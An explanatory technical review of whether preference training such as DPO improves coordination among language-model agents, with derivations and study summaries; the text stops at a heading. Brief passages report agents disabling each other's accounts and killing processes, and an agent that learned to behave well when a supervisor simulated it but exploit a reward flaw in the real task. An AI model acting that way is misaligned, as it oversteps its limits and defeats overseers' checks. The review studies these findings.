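# Does preference training on successful teammates' messages improve coordination between language-model agents?

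## Language-model teammates and how preference training works

A language-model agent is a large language model that uses tools, such as a calendar or a code repository, to work through a task in several steps without a person approving each one. Developers now run these agents in teams that divide the work and message one another. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of texts, one better and one worse, so that it learns to favour the better kind. Its inventors used it to fit models to human preferences. Other researchers have since applied it to teams, using messages or whole stretches of joint work from successful runs as the better texts.

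The question is whether agents with this training coordinate better than the base model, which here means the model before team training. Its developer has usually already tuned that model to follow instructions. Agents coordinate when their choices fit together so that the team does better on a shared task. The measure of coordination is therefore the team's results, and talking more or more warmly does not count as better coordination by itself.

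Suppose two agents have to arrange a delivery. Agent A has the warehouse schedule, which allows loading on Monday, Wednesday or Friday. Agent B has the customer's calendar, which leaves Wednesday and Thursday free, so only Wednesday works. Each agent can send one message, starting with A, before booking a day on its own. If A writes "Great to be working with you, let's find a day that suits everyone!", B learns nothing about loading. B has to guess between Wednesday and Thursday, and is right half the time. If A writes "Loading possible Mon, Wed, Fri only", B can compare the two lists and answer "Wednesday".

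The second message is useful because the partner acts better with it than without it. The first has a pleasant tone, which is a surface feature, meaning a property of form that can accompany success without causing it. The delivery still arrives in half of the runs that begin with the cheerful message, so anyone who collects messages from successful runs will collect that one too.

### The case for training teams

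*Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that developers do not explicitly train most general-purpose models to cooperate, so the models often struggle to coordinate. Two other 2026 publications show how agents struggle when they work as peers.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments with the company's Claude models. In the one closest to the delivery example, groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two investments, and then voted. The facts all four agents shared favoured the wrong option, and the facts favouring the right one were each known to only one agent. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of episodes and groups running other Claude models in 17–36%, while a single agent given all the facts came close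 to 100%. In another experiment, swarms of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building text-based fantasy games, all of which were bad. In the large swarms, agents on two older models left most of their code changes unmerged. Two newer models avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files, and only Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged its work. In a third experiment, three agents had incompatible orders, each to rewrite the same program in a different language. They disabled each other's accounts and killed each other's processes, though 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce.

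Anthropic concludes that making individual agents more intelligent or better aligned does not by itself produce coordination. The voting experiment only partly supports this, because more capable models scored higher. A better base model may therefore provide some of the improvement that team training is meant to provide.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, compared teams in which each agent serves one user with a single coordinator that serves everyone. It tested up to five models from three companies on 77 scenarios in four environments. In the first environment, researchers' agents share an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other reached 30% of the best achievable value, while the coordinator reached 64%. In the second, four agents try to get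 code changes merged before a release freeze, and the same model reached 81% as a team and 92% as a coordinator. In the third, a fully booked clinic has to fit in urgent patients. Opus 5 teams booked the urgent patient in time and rebooked the displaced one in 70.5% of cases, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator. In the fourth, personal assistants put together a joint food order or travel booking, and the coordinator honoured one user's specific request about twice as often as the teams did.

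These agents had no built-in shared goal, so part of the loss may come from competing interests, which a team with one common task would not face. Training agents to word messages better also helps little when the partner has not read the message, or has read it and does not act. In the personal-assistant episodes that ended in an order, the request was sent to the agent placing the order in 94–99% of cases, but it had entered that agent's context by the time of the order in only 47–67%. In the clinic, when facts about a patient arrived over several calls and an Opus 5 team missed the deadline, the acting agent had every relevant fact at its last action in 57% of cases.

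Other evidence supports this, though models differ widely. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) scored 18 models only on tasks that each could solve alone, and every score fell by 20.2 to 46.6 points once a teammate created a problem. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* reports that teams fail to match their most expert member even when they know who it is, and Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that coding agents lose nearly half their capability in pairs. In contrast, Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes 1,000 agents that used a shared database to reproduce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, though this is the developer's own account of one project. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), GPT-6 Astra agents with a shared store to write in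 coordinated in 50 of 50 trials, while Gemini 3.7 Flash agents with the same kind of store coordinated in none of 100. The claim that untrained models cannot coordinate is therefore too strong, and a result for one base model may not hold for another.

### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

DPO needs preference pairs, each consisting of a situation $x$ and two texts written for it, the winner $y_w$ and the loser $y_l$. In the delivery example, $x$ is all the text A is given before it writes: its instructions, the warehouse schedule and any earlier messages. The informative message could be the winner and the cheerful one the loser.

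To turn such comparisons into something a model can learn from, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that each text has a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of preferring one text depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

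If two texts have equal rewards, each has a 0.5 probability of being preferred. A text whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred with probability 0.73, and one whose reward is higher by 3 with probability 0.95, so the formula still allows the worse text to be preferred sometimes.

The next step concerns what a model should do once it has such rewards. The usual aim is to write texts with high reward while staying near a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A penalty of strength $\beta$ on the distance between the two keeps the model from drifting. This problem has an exact solution: the best model $\pi^*$ takes the reference probability of each text, multiplies it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and divides by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution around to express the reward through the model:

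$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible text, far too expensive to compute. But it is the same for both texts in a pair, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between their rewards, so it drops out. What remains is the DPO loss for one pair, which training averages over all pairs and then reduces:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

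Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and the log-ratio $\rho(y)$ is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that $\pi_\theta$ gives a text $y$ and the probability that the reference model gives it. The log-ratio is positive if training has made the text more likely. The margin is $\beta$ times the difference $\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)$, where $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ is the loser. The function $\sigma$ turns the margin into a predicted probability that the winner is the better text, and the negative logarithm makes the loss large when that probability is low.

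Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, the winner's log-ratio is +2 and the loser's is −1. The model then gives the winner about 7.4 times the probability that the reference does, and the loser about 0.37 times. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3, so the predicted preference is $\sigma(0.3) = 0.574$ and the loss is −log 0.574 = 0.554. At the start of training, when the model matches its reference, both log-ratios are 0, the prediction is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. Even with a sevenfold rise in the winner's probability, the prediction has risen by only about seven percentage points, because a small $\beta$ allows the model to move far from the reference before the loss flattens out. Each pair's weight in the gradient is proportional to one minus the predicted preference, here 0.426, so it shrinks as the model learns to rank the winner above the loser.

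The margin depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so −1 for the winning message and −4 for the losing one give the same margin of 0.3. The loss falls even though the winning message has become less likely than it was before training. A lower DPO loss therefore does not guarantee that A will send the winning message more often.

The formula also has no term for the partner. B's reading of the message and B's booking can affect training only through the choice of which message to label the winner. If the cheerful message gets that label, training raises its probability just as readily.

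### Other ways to learn from the same runs

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a simpler method that trains the model to reproduce chosen examples and uses no losers. If a winner and a loser open with the same greeting and then differ, the greeting contributes equally to both log-ratios in the DPO margin and cancels, whereas SFT trains the model to repeat it. Both methods favor a greeting that occurs only in winners. Rafailov and colleagues tested fine-tuning on winners alone as a baseline for summarizing Reddit posts and found no significant improvement over the starting model, a version of GPT-J already tuned on human-written summaries. When they applied DPO to the same starting model, GPT-4 judged its summaries better than the human-written references in about 61% of comparisons.

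Reinforcement learning from a learned reward model starts by fitting a separate network to the preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula, so that it can score any text. The language model then writes new texts, the network scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring texts more likely, again with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. This method has the same goal as DPO in theory but takes more computation. PPO reached 57% on the Reddit summaries. The advantage of this method is that the model learns from online data, meaning texts it has just written. Standard DPO uses offline data, collected once before training, so an agent whose messages have since changed gets no feedback on the new ones. Liu and colleagues therefore collect fresh pairs as their agents change.

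*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs neither pairs nor a critic, the extra network that PPO trains to predict the expected reward. For each task, the model produces a group of outputs, and each receives a numerical reward. In the version in *AgentMath* (2025), an output's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of four deliveries arrive (reward 1) and two fail (reward 0), the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the successful outputs get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. Training then makes every part of a successful output more likely, including any small talk it contains.

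GRPO and related methods can be used for multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents act together and training reinforces behavior that earned the team a higher reward. Someone must be able to specify that reward. Liu and colleagues use preferences because complete and accurate metrics for collaborative work are often unavailable, while an annotator may still be able to say which of two results is better.

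### Which messages count as good

The phrase "high-performing teammate messages" covers three quite different ways of picking winners.

"Successful teammates' messages" most commonly means messages from runs that scored well. Each message then gets an outcome label, which is based on how well the whole team did, and nobody assesses the message itself. In Liu and colleagues' procedure, a human or AI annotator compares two complete runs of the same task, marks the one with the higher total reward as the winner and discards ties. The training set contains only the pairs whose winners scored highest. Everything the agents wrote in a winning run gets the winning label, including habits of style that merely happen to be common among able teams.

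A message can also qualify because a stronger model wrote it. The weaker agents then learn to prefer the stronger model's messages to their own, which may teach them what to report, or only to imitate its style. Another risk arises if the stronger model had information that the trained agent will lack. A model with both the warehouse schedule and the customer's calendar would write "Wednesday", and agent A, trained on that message, would learn to name a day it cannot work out. In practice, the two kinds of selection can mix. Liu and colleagues allow the comparison runs to come from earlier versions of the agents or from other models. The better run is still preferred, but if another model produces most of the better runs, the agents mostly learn to imitate it.

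Finally, a judge or the partner may have rated the message highly. Such a rating is at least based on the message itself, but the message's form also affects it. When Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare pairs of summaries, it preferred longer and more repetitive ones than people did. It chose the DPO summary over a rival in 47% of comparisons, or 54% when the prompt also asked about concision, while human raters chose it in 58%. The partner's rating is more closely tied to the task, but it is still an opinion. B could give the cheerful message full marks and still book Thursday. Comparing what B does after receiving the message with what B would have done without it is a different measurement, and a harder one to obtain.

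### What a fair comparison with the base model requires

If a trained team beats its base model, the gain can be attributed to training only if nothing else changed, and prompts are the easiest thing to change by accident. In the clinic environment, Paliskara and colleagues added three instructions for every agent: do not redirect an urgent patient to any alternative to a same-day visit, act on information that arrives through another caller, and book before ending the call. Success for Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3% without any training. If a study gave its trained agents a better prompt than the base model, the prompt alone could produce a gain of that size. Studies should also make a serious effort to write good instructions for the base model, since prompting is an alternative that takes fewer resources than training.

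The trained and base-model teams also need the same rules for who may write to whom, how often, and when messages arrive. In the same clinic, Opus 5 teams did 11.5 points better without direct messages than with them, on episodes run under both conditions. Teams without direct messages could still leave notes in shared patient records. If the trained and base-model teams communicate through different channels, the channel may explain a difference in their results.

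Token budgets matter because agents that use more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) usually have more chances to get things right. In Anthropic's experiment with software vulnerabilities, 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 vulnerabilities, and agents working separately found 21. These counts are misleading because the forum group used 27 million tokens and the separate agents used 6.5 million, and about half of the group's finds were outside the directories that the separate agents were told to search. Within those directories, the two methods found similar numbers of vulnerabilities per token. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* reports a similar pattern for reasoning tasks, where a single agent with the same computing budget almost always matched or beat a team. *Do More Agents Help?* (Lin, 2026) compared six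 multi-agent systems with a matched single agent on ten benchmarks, using the older model GPT-4.1 and holding tools, answer format, usage accounting and logging constant. At most one of the six systems did better than the single agent.

The same concern applies to the untrained baseline in tests of preference training. Rafailov and colleagues sampled 128 answers per dialogue prompt from DPO's starting model and kept the one a reward model scored highest. This came close to matching DPO. Extra sampling can therefore substitute for training, though it takes much more computation per answer.

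Results can vary a lot between runs, so a single run settles little. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* includes a direct replication of an earlier experiment, and one model's coordination rate was 28 points lower the second time, although the overall pattern held. Paliskara and colleagues usually ran 20 episodes per scenario for each type of team and gave 95% intervals. This is a reasonable standard, but it takes a lot of compute. A single pass through 74 of their scenarios with an Opus 5 team processes about 3.4 billion tokens. Training adds more randomness. Two DPO runs on the same pairs can produce different models, so repeated tests of one trained model cannot show how reliably the method works.

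## What formal analysis says a team's success can teach about one message

Training on outcome labels derives a signal for each message from a single label on the whole run, which may contain dozens of messages. Formal analysis shows that this signal can be wrong even when every label is correct.

### One verdict for every message

When DPO trains an agent on whole runs, each text in a preference pair is everything the agent wrote during a run. The log-probability of that text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its messages, so the log-ratio in the DPO loss splits up in the same way:

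$$\rho(\text{run}) = \sum_{t} \big[\log \pi_\theta(m_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(m_t \mid s_t)\big]$$

Here $m_t$ is the agent's $t$-th message and $s_t$ is the conversation before it. A training step therefore pushes up the probability of every message in the winning run, and pushes down the probability of every message in the losing run, with the same weight.

This does less harm than one might expect. If agents thank each other equally often in winning and losing runs, the pushes toward and away from thanking cancel over many pairs. Outcome labels also work well when a message decides the result. If agent A in the delivery example sends the informative message in half of its runs and the cheerful one in the other half, and the informative message always leads to a delivery, then every failed run contains the cheerful message. No pair can therefore favour the cheerful message over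 the informative one. Outcome labels mislead when some feature of the messages accompanies success without causing it.

### A worked example in which messages do nothing

In a hypothetical 1,000 runs of a task, messages have no effect. Strong teams produce 500 of the runs, succeed in 80% of them and write polished messages in 90%. Weak teams produce the other 500, succeed in 40% and write polished messages in 30%. Within each type of team, polish and success are independent.

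| Team type | Successful, polished | Successful, plain | Failed, polished | Failed, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (500 runs) | 360 | 40 | 90 | 10 |
| Weak (500 runs) | 60 | 140 | 90 | 210 |
| All (1,000 runs) | 420 | 180 | 180 | 220 |

Polish appears in 420 of the 600 successes (70%) and 180 of the 400 failures (45%). If we draw each pair's winner at random from the successes and its loser at random from the failures, the winner is polished and the loser plain in 0.70 × 0.55 = 38.5% of pairs, and the reverse holds in 0.30 × 0.45 = 13.5%. The remaining 48% carry no information about polish because both runs are polished or both are plain. Among the pairs that differ in polish, the winner is the polished run in 38.5 / 52 = 74%.

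Most of this comes from pairs that match a strong team's success with a weak team's failure. These make up half of all pairs, and in them the preferred message is polished and the rejected one plain 21 times as often as the reverse. The labels are all accurate, but they mostly record which kind of team wrote the message.

To see what DPO does with these pairs, suppose the agent can write only two messages, one polished and one plain. The loss is lowest when the model's predicted preference equals the share of pairs that favour polish:

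$$\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(\text{polished}) - \rho(\text{plain})]\big) = 0.74 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \rho(\text{polished}) - \rho(\text{plain}) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{0.385}{0.135} \approx \frac{1.05}{\beta}$$

Training multiplies the odds of a polished message by a factor whose logarithm is the difference between the two log-ratios. That factor is therefore about $2.85^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.85 at $\beta = 1$ and more than 35,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. Before training, an agent from a weak team writes a polished message 30% of the time. After training, it would do so 55% of the time at $\beta = 1$, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it would write a plain message only about once in 15,000 times. Its team would still succeed in 40% of runs.

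These figures describe the optimum, which training would reach only with unlimited pairs and enough steps. Real training moves in the same direction but usually stops well short.

The same arithmetic shows that DPO can reinforce a useless feature more than a useful one. Suppose that, in identical teams, passing on some piece of information raises the success rate from 50% to 60%. Among pairs that differ in whether the agent passed it on, the preferred message includes it 60% of the time, and the optimum at $\beta = 1$ multiplies the odds of passing it on by 1.5. The increase for polish is larger, even though polish does nothing, because DPO fits the observed association with success.

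Pairing runs within one type of team removes the effect. Among strong teams, 90% of both successes and failures are polished, so pairs with a polished winner and a plain loser are as common as the reverse (9% each). Among weak teams, each kind makes up 21% of pairs. The predicted preference for polish is then 0.5 and the odds of polish don't change, while messages with information that really helps still win more than half of their pairs. This method requires developers to know which type of team produced each run, and teams that nearly always succeed provide few losing runs to pair.

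Comparing two runs of the same task, as Liu and colleagues do, removes differences in task difficulty but not necessarily differences between teams, since different models may have produced the two runs. Even within one team, an agent that happens to understand the task on one attempt may write more clearly and act better, with no help from its partner. Branching several continuations from the same point in one conversation would remove much of that difference in understanding.

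### Length and style in single-agent training

The polish example is invented, but DPO on single agents has produced a similar pattern with length. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on human preferences between dialogue replies and between summaries of Reddit posts. The preferred replies were on average only about 5% longer than the rejected ones, and the preferred summaries about 8% longer, but the trained model wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. Smaller values of $\beta$ gave longer answers, just as they make the factor $2.85^{1/\beta}$ larger.

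Park and colleagues then looked at the score that DPO implicitly gives each text, which is $\beta$ times its log-ratio. This score had little or no correlation with length on texts from the training data, but length explained 30–46% of its variation on answers that the trained model had written. A check of the training pairs would have missed this bias, which showed up only in new text outside the range of the data. For a team, the equivalent check has to use messages that the agents write after training.

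Their remedy subtracts a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward, which adds $\alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)$ to the margin, where $|y|$ is a text's length in tokens. If the winner is 20 tokens longer and $\alpha$ is 0.01, the pair starts with a margin of 0.2. Length already accounts for part of the preference, so the model learns less from that pair. A pair whose winner is shorter starts with a negative margin and gets more weight.

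With GPT-4 as judge and answer lengths matched, the corrected models' win rates were higher by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. On the dialogues, standard DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of a pass through the data, when its answers had almost doubled in length. The corrected model kept improving for two passes. Park and colleagues suspect that standard training exploits length early and then fails to learn subtler qualities. They tested one model size on two datasets, so the effect may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

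The loss itself is part of the explanation. A text's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so a longer text contributes more terms to the gradient. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical survey, concludes that this encourages verbosity whenever winners are systematically longer. It describes SimPO, a DPO variant that uses log-probability per token, as a direct response to this problem. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a proof that DPO is sensitive to length, and a corrected version that shortened outputs by 10–40% while improving performance. Length is a special case because the loss does not amplify polish or tone in this way, though a model can still learn them from the pairs, as in the worked example.

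Correcting for length leaves such features in place. *BA-DPO* (2026) corrects for a bias on whatever attribute the developer declares, and its experiments show that correcting for length does not remove a bias on a second attribute. It also cites 2025 work in which lists, markdown formatting and emojis biased training much as length does. Developers can easily count tokens and emojis, but they would find it harder to measure how confident or courteous a message sounds, and both qualities could plausibly differ between strong and weak teams.

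*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) is the closest match to the worked example's strong and weak teams. It studies DPO on pairs drawn from two fixed generator models, so any difference between the two models' writing can serve as a shortcut. Length alone was a shortcut in the pairs from Qwen and Gemma models. Responses from one pair of Olmo 2 models differed little in length, but training on them still led to poor results. Style was another possible shortcut, since a simple classifier could easily use features such as bold text and hash marks to tell the paired models apart. The study did not vary those features during training, so it shows that the shortcut was available but not how much of the poor result it caused.

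The choice of labeller matters too. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), the earlier work that this study examines, compared preferences labelled by GPT-4o with preferences based only on model size. Training on the GPT-4o labels produced answers about 200 characters longer on average, probably because GPT-4o is biased towards longer texts. Labels based on a task's result avoid the labelling model's biases, but they can introduce a stylistic preference from the teams, as the polish example shows.

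*Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) tried another remedy, describing the preferred style and tone in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) during DPO training. Biases towards particular features and towards length both fell considerably compared with DPO without those descriptions. This remedy also requires knowing in advance which features to describe.

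### When the partner reinterprets the message

Even if style had no influence, the effect of A's message would still depend on B, which may misread the message, weigh it against what it already believes, or ignore it. A modified-action Markov decision process models this situation formally. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving to each next state, and rewards. For agent A, the state $s$ is the conversation so far and each possible message is an action. The modified version adds a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, the probability that action $a$ takes effect in state $s$ when the agent follows policy $\pi$, its rule for choosing actions.

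Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, introduced this model for reinforcement-learning agents whose actions a supervisor may override or damaged hardware may distort. They proved that the effect on learning depends on the learner's objective. An algorithm that only tracks which policies earn the most total reward, such as an evolutionary search, takes the modifications into account. Q-learning and similar algorithms instead look for values that satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

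$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big]$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in state $s$, which is the immediate reward $R$ plus the best value obtainable afterward, discounted by a factor $\gamma$. The equation does not include $P_A$ and assumes that the agent can carry out the best next action $a'$. Its solution is therefore the best policy for a world without modifications.

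One of Langlois and Everitt's experiments illustrates the difference. An agent crosses a grid to reach a goal and can drink a bottle of whisky on the way. Drinking earns a small reward but makes most later moves random. The agent trained with Q-learning drank the whisky, because Q-learning valued the later moves as if the agent could still choose them. The agent trained with an evolutionary algorithm avoided it.

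Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2025), in *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, apply the model to conversation. An adviser with policy $\pi^I$ writes a message $a'$, and a partner with policy $\pi^C$ turns it into $a$, the version that affects the discussion:

$$P_A(a \mid s, \pi^I) = \sum_{a'} \pi^I(a' \mid s)\,\pi^C(a \mid s, a')$$

One example is a card puzzle. Four cards show D, A, 4 and 7, and a group must find the smallest set to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7. An adviser correctly suggests turning over an odd number but does not say that the 4 should be left alone. The group accepts the advice but also keeps the 4, so it settles on the wrong answer of A, 7 and 4.

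Nath and colleagues then prove that an adviser trained with DPO is optimal only if its messages take effect unmodified. They prove the same for identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO that trains the difference between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target of $1/(2\beta)$. The proof first writes the trained model in the form

$$\pi^I(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\beta}}$$

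where $Q$ satisfies the Bellman optimality equation for the process without modifications. It establishes this for single tokens and extends it to whole messages. It then observes that neither the loss nor its gradient contains $\pi^C$ or $P_A$, and applies Langlois and Everitt's result. The theorem as stated covers a whole family of preference methods, but the detailed proof treats only IPO and, separately, DPO.

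An agent that assumed its teammate would read every message as intended could choose the worse message. Suppose A can send the code "M/W/F", which lists all three loading days, or the sentence "The warehouse can load on Monday or Wednesday", which leaves out Friday. The delivery always arrives if B reads the code correctly, but B misreads it half the time and then guesses, with an even chance of being right, so the code succeeds in 75% of runs. B always understands the sentence, which succeeds in 90% of runs because Friday is the only day that works for the other 10% of deliveries. If A assumed that B would read either message correctly, it would expect the code to succeed every time and would send it, even though the sentence succeeds more often.

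Whether DPO makes this mistake depends on where the labels come from. Suppose B is a fixed model that reads the message and books a day, and each label records whether the delivery then arrived. If we pair a run using the code with a run using the sentence, the sentence succeeds and the code fails in 0.90 × 0.25 = 22.5% of pairs, and the reverse happens in 0.10 × 0.75 = 7.5%. Three quarters of the pairs with a winner therefore favour the sentence, and at $\beta = 1$ DPO triples the odds that A sends the sentence rather than the code. A has learned to allow for B's misreadings because they affected the labels.

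In formal terms, the labels reflect an average reward for the message as A wrote it:

$$\bar{R}(s,a') = \sum_a \pi^C(a \mid s,a')\,R(s,a)$$

This is 0.75 for the code and 0.90 for the sentence. An agent that is optimal for $\bar{R}$ makes the right choice for this partner, even though its training treats every message as taking effect unmodified, because the partner has become part of the environment. In Langlois and Everitt's whisky example, Q-learning likewise treats the drunken stumbling as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky, provided the learner records the move it chose instead of the move that took place. DPO pairs also record the message as its author wrote it.

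The objection applies even to Nath and colleagues' data. GPT-4o played the group, replying to each of several candidate messages and at the same time scoring each from 1 to 10 for its effect on progress. The highest-scoring message became the winner and the lowest-scoring one the loser. The group's reaction could therefore influence the labels, but only through GPT-4o's own estimate of progress, which is weaker evidence than the task's result.

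The theorem correctly describes what the loss contains, but it does not show that DPO must ignore a fixed partner. It does describe a danger when the labels do not take the partner into account. A judge who compared the code with the sentence without watching B would probably prefer the code because it seems more complete, and DPO would train the model to send the message that works worse.

Training can also reduce the team's success if A later works with a different partner. If a new B always reads the code correctly, the code succeeds in every run and the sentence in 90% of runs, yet training has tripled the odds that A sends the sentence. In the experiments run alongside the theorem, the trained advisers worked with partners other than the one whose reactions shaped the labels.

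Even careful outcome labels fail if the partner responds to the sender's habits as well as to the message. Suppose A marks 5% of its messages "URGENT" and B acts on them quickly. Those messages will often appear in winning runs, so DPO will make them more common. Once A marks most of its messages "URGENT", B may start to ignore the mark. This effect is missing from the stored labels because they were collected when A rarely used the mark. Langlois and Everitt note that a modification can be treated as part of the environment only if it depends on what the policy does in the current state.

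Another of their experiments deliberately violates this condition. Before an agent does a real task, a supervisor runs its policy in a simulation, and aborts the real task if the agent exploits a flaw in the reward during the simulation. In all 100 training runs, Q-learning ended up choosing the real task while still attempting the exploit in the simulation, so the supervisor kept aborting the task. The evolutionary algorithm earned more reward, but it did so by learning to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in the real task.

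### Teammates that change during training

In team training the partner usually does change, because developers are training it too. *TeamTR* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses teams whose agents take turns writing in a shared conversation and whose developers update one agent at a time. To save computation, developers may collect runs once at the start of a training stage and use them for every agent. But after agent 1's update, agent 2 will work in conversations that contain agent 1's new messages, while its training data still contain the old ones. By the time developers reach agent 8, the data are out of date for seven teammates.

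The analysis limits each update to a fixed size $\delta$, measured as a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which grows as the agent's new message probabilities move away from its old ones. Each change to an agent can shift the distribution of conversations by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\delta}$. If developers collect new runs after every update, each agent's update incurs one such penalty, and a team of $n$ agents incurs $n\sqrt{\delta}$ in total. With stored runs, the $i$-th agent incurs its own penalty and one more for each of the $i-1$ teammates already updated:

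$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} i\,\sqrt{\delta} = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}\sqrt{\delta}$$

For three agents, the total error is 6 units with stored runs and 3 with new ones. For eight agents, the totals are 36 and 8, and for sixteen they are 136 and 16. The error grows with the square of the number of agents when the runs are stored, and linearly when they are new.

These penalties reduce a guaranteed minimum improvement, so they are worst-case figures and do not predict how much a team will lose. The guarantee can be very loose. With the $\delta$ of 0.01 that Xie and colleagues used and a discount factor of, say, 0.9, the penalty for one update exceeds the largest gain the formula allows, even with new runs. The useful part of the theory is its testable prediction of how the error grows with team size.

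Xie and colleagues tested it with teams of small Qwen3-1.7B models on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. They measured the gap between training estimates from stored runs and estimates from new ones. When training reused stored runs, the gap grew roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.94. Under their method, TeamTR, which collects new runs before each update and enforces the limit on the update's size, it grew roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.07. With eight agents, the team trained on stored runs reached 58.7% accuracy and the TeamTR team reached 87.9%.

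The problem persisted with larger models. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, a team of three Qwen3-8B agents scored 71.1% when trained on stored runs and 88.1% when trained with TeamTR. New runs alone did not produce that gain, since the team scored 68.3% with new runs but no limit on update size. TeamTR used only about 11% more tokens than training on stored runs.

Xie and colleagues also replaced a 1.5B model with the more capable Qwen3-8B partway through a team's training, and the AIME score immediately fell by 18%. Adjusting the new agent beforehand on 500 sample conversations from the existing team largely prevented the fall. A stronger agent can therefore make a team temporarily worse if it does not write and respond in the way its teammates have adapted to.

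The proof assumes that only one agent acts at a time, which excludes teams whose agents write or use tools simultaneously. The training method is also closer to GRPO than to DPO, so nobody has shown that errors in DPO training on stored pairs grow with the square of team size. The underlying problem still applies to DPO, and arguably affects it more, because stored pairs become more outdated each time a teammate is updated. The situation $x$ in a stored pair contains messages from an earlier version of the teammate, and the label records how that version reacted.

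The natural response is to collect fresh pairs, as Liu and colleagues do, but the benefit depends on how often developers do it. In the AIME experiment, collecting new runs after every second update raised the score from 71.1% to 79.3%, a gain slightly less than half as large as the one from collecting them before every update.

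## Experiments that train a whole team on its better joint results

Liu and colleagues applied DPO to whole teams of language-model agents and tested both stored and fresh pairs. Their framework, multi-agent preference learning (MAPL), trains the agents in rounds. In the first round, the agents attempt each task twice. In later rounds, they attempt it once, and a second source of runs, the comparator, supplies the other attempt. The two attempts are compared using a scoring rule, and the agents train on the best-scoring pairs before the next round.

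MAPL has two versions. Multi-agent DPO (MADPO) trains the agents directly on the pairs. Multi-agent reinforcement learning from human feedback (MARLHF) first fits a reward model to the pairs and then trains the agents to score well on it. Despite the similar name, *O-MAPL* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) is a separate method for multi-agent reinforcement learning from stored preferences and does not train language models.

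### Two agents that exchange no messages

The main experiments use teams of two small Qwen models on four tasks:

- **Summaries.** Two Qwen3-1.7B agents summarise a Reddit post. One writes a short summary and the other a detailed one.
- **Code.** Two Qwen2.5-Coder-3B agents solve a basic Python problem. One writes a helper function, and the other writes the main function, which can call the helper.
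- **Function calls.** Two Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 agents answer a request that needs several calls to software tools, and should divide the calls between them.
- **Travel plans.** Two agents on the same 4B model plan a trip of up to five days. One handles the route, transport and accommodation, and the other handles meals and attractions.

In the decentralised arrangement, each agent sees only its own prompt, and a program merges the two outputs. The prompts for function calls and travel plans tell the agents that they cannot communicate. Neither agent reads what its partner writes, so their outputs are parts of a joint answer, not messages. Both agents also see the same request, so neither holds facts that the other needs. The experiment therefore tests coordination more directly than communication, because the agents have to learn compatible habits.

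In the centralised arrangement, a single coordinator receives all the information and writes both parts of the answer. It has 4 to 8 billion parameters, about as many as the two agents combined. Training it is closer to training one agent than to training a team, so the decentralised results are more relevant to coordination.

### How the loss treats a joint run

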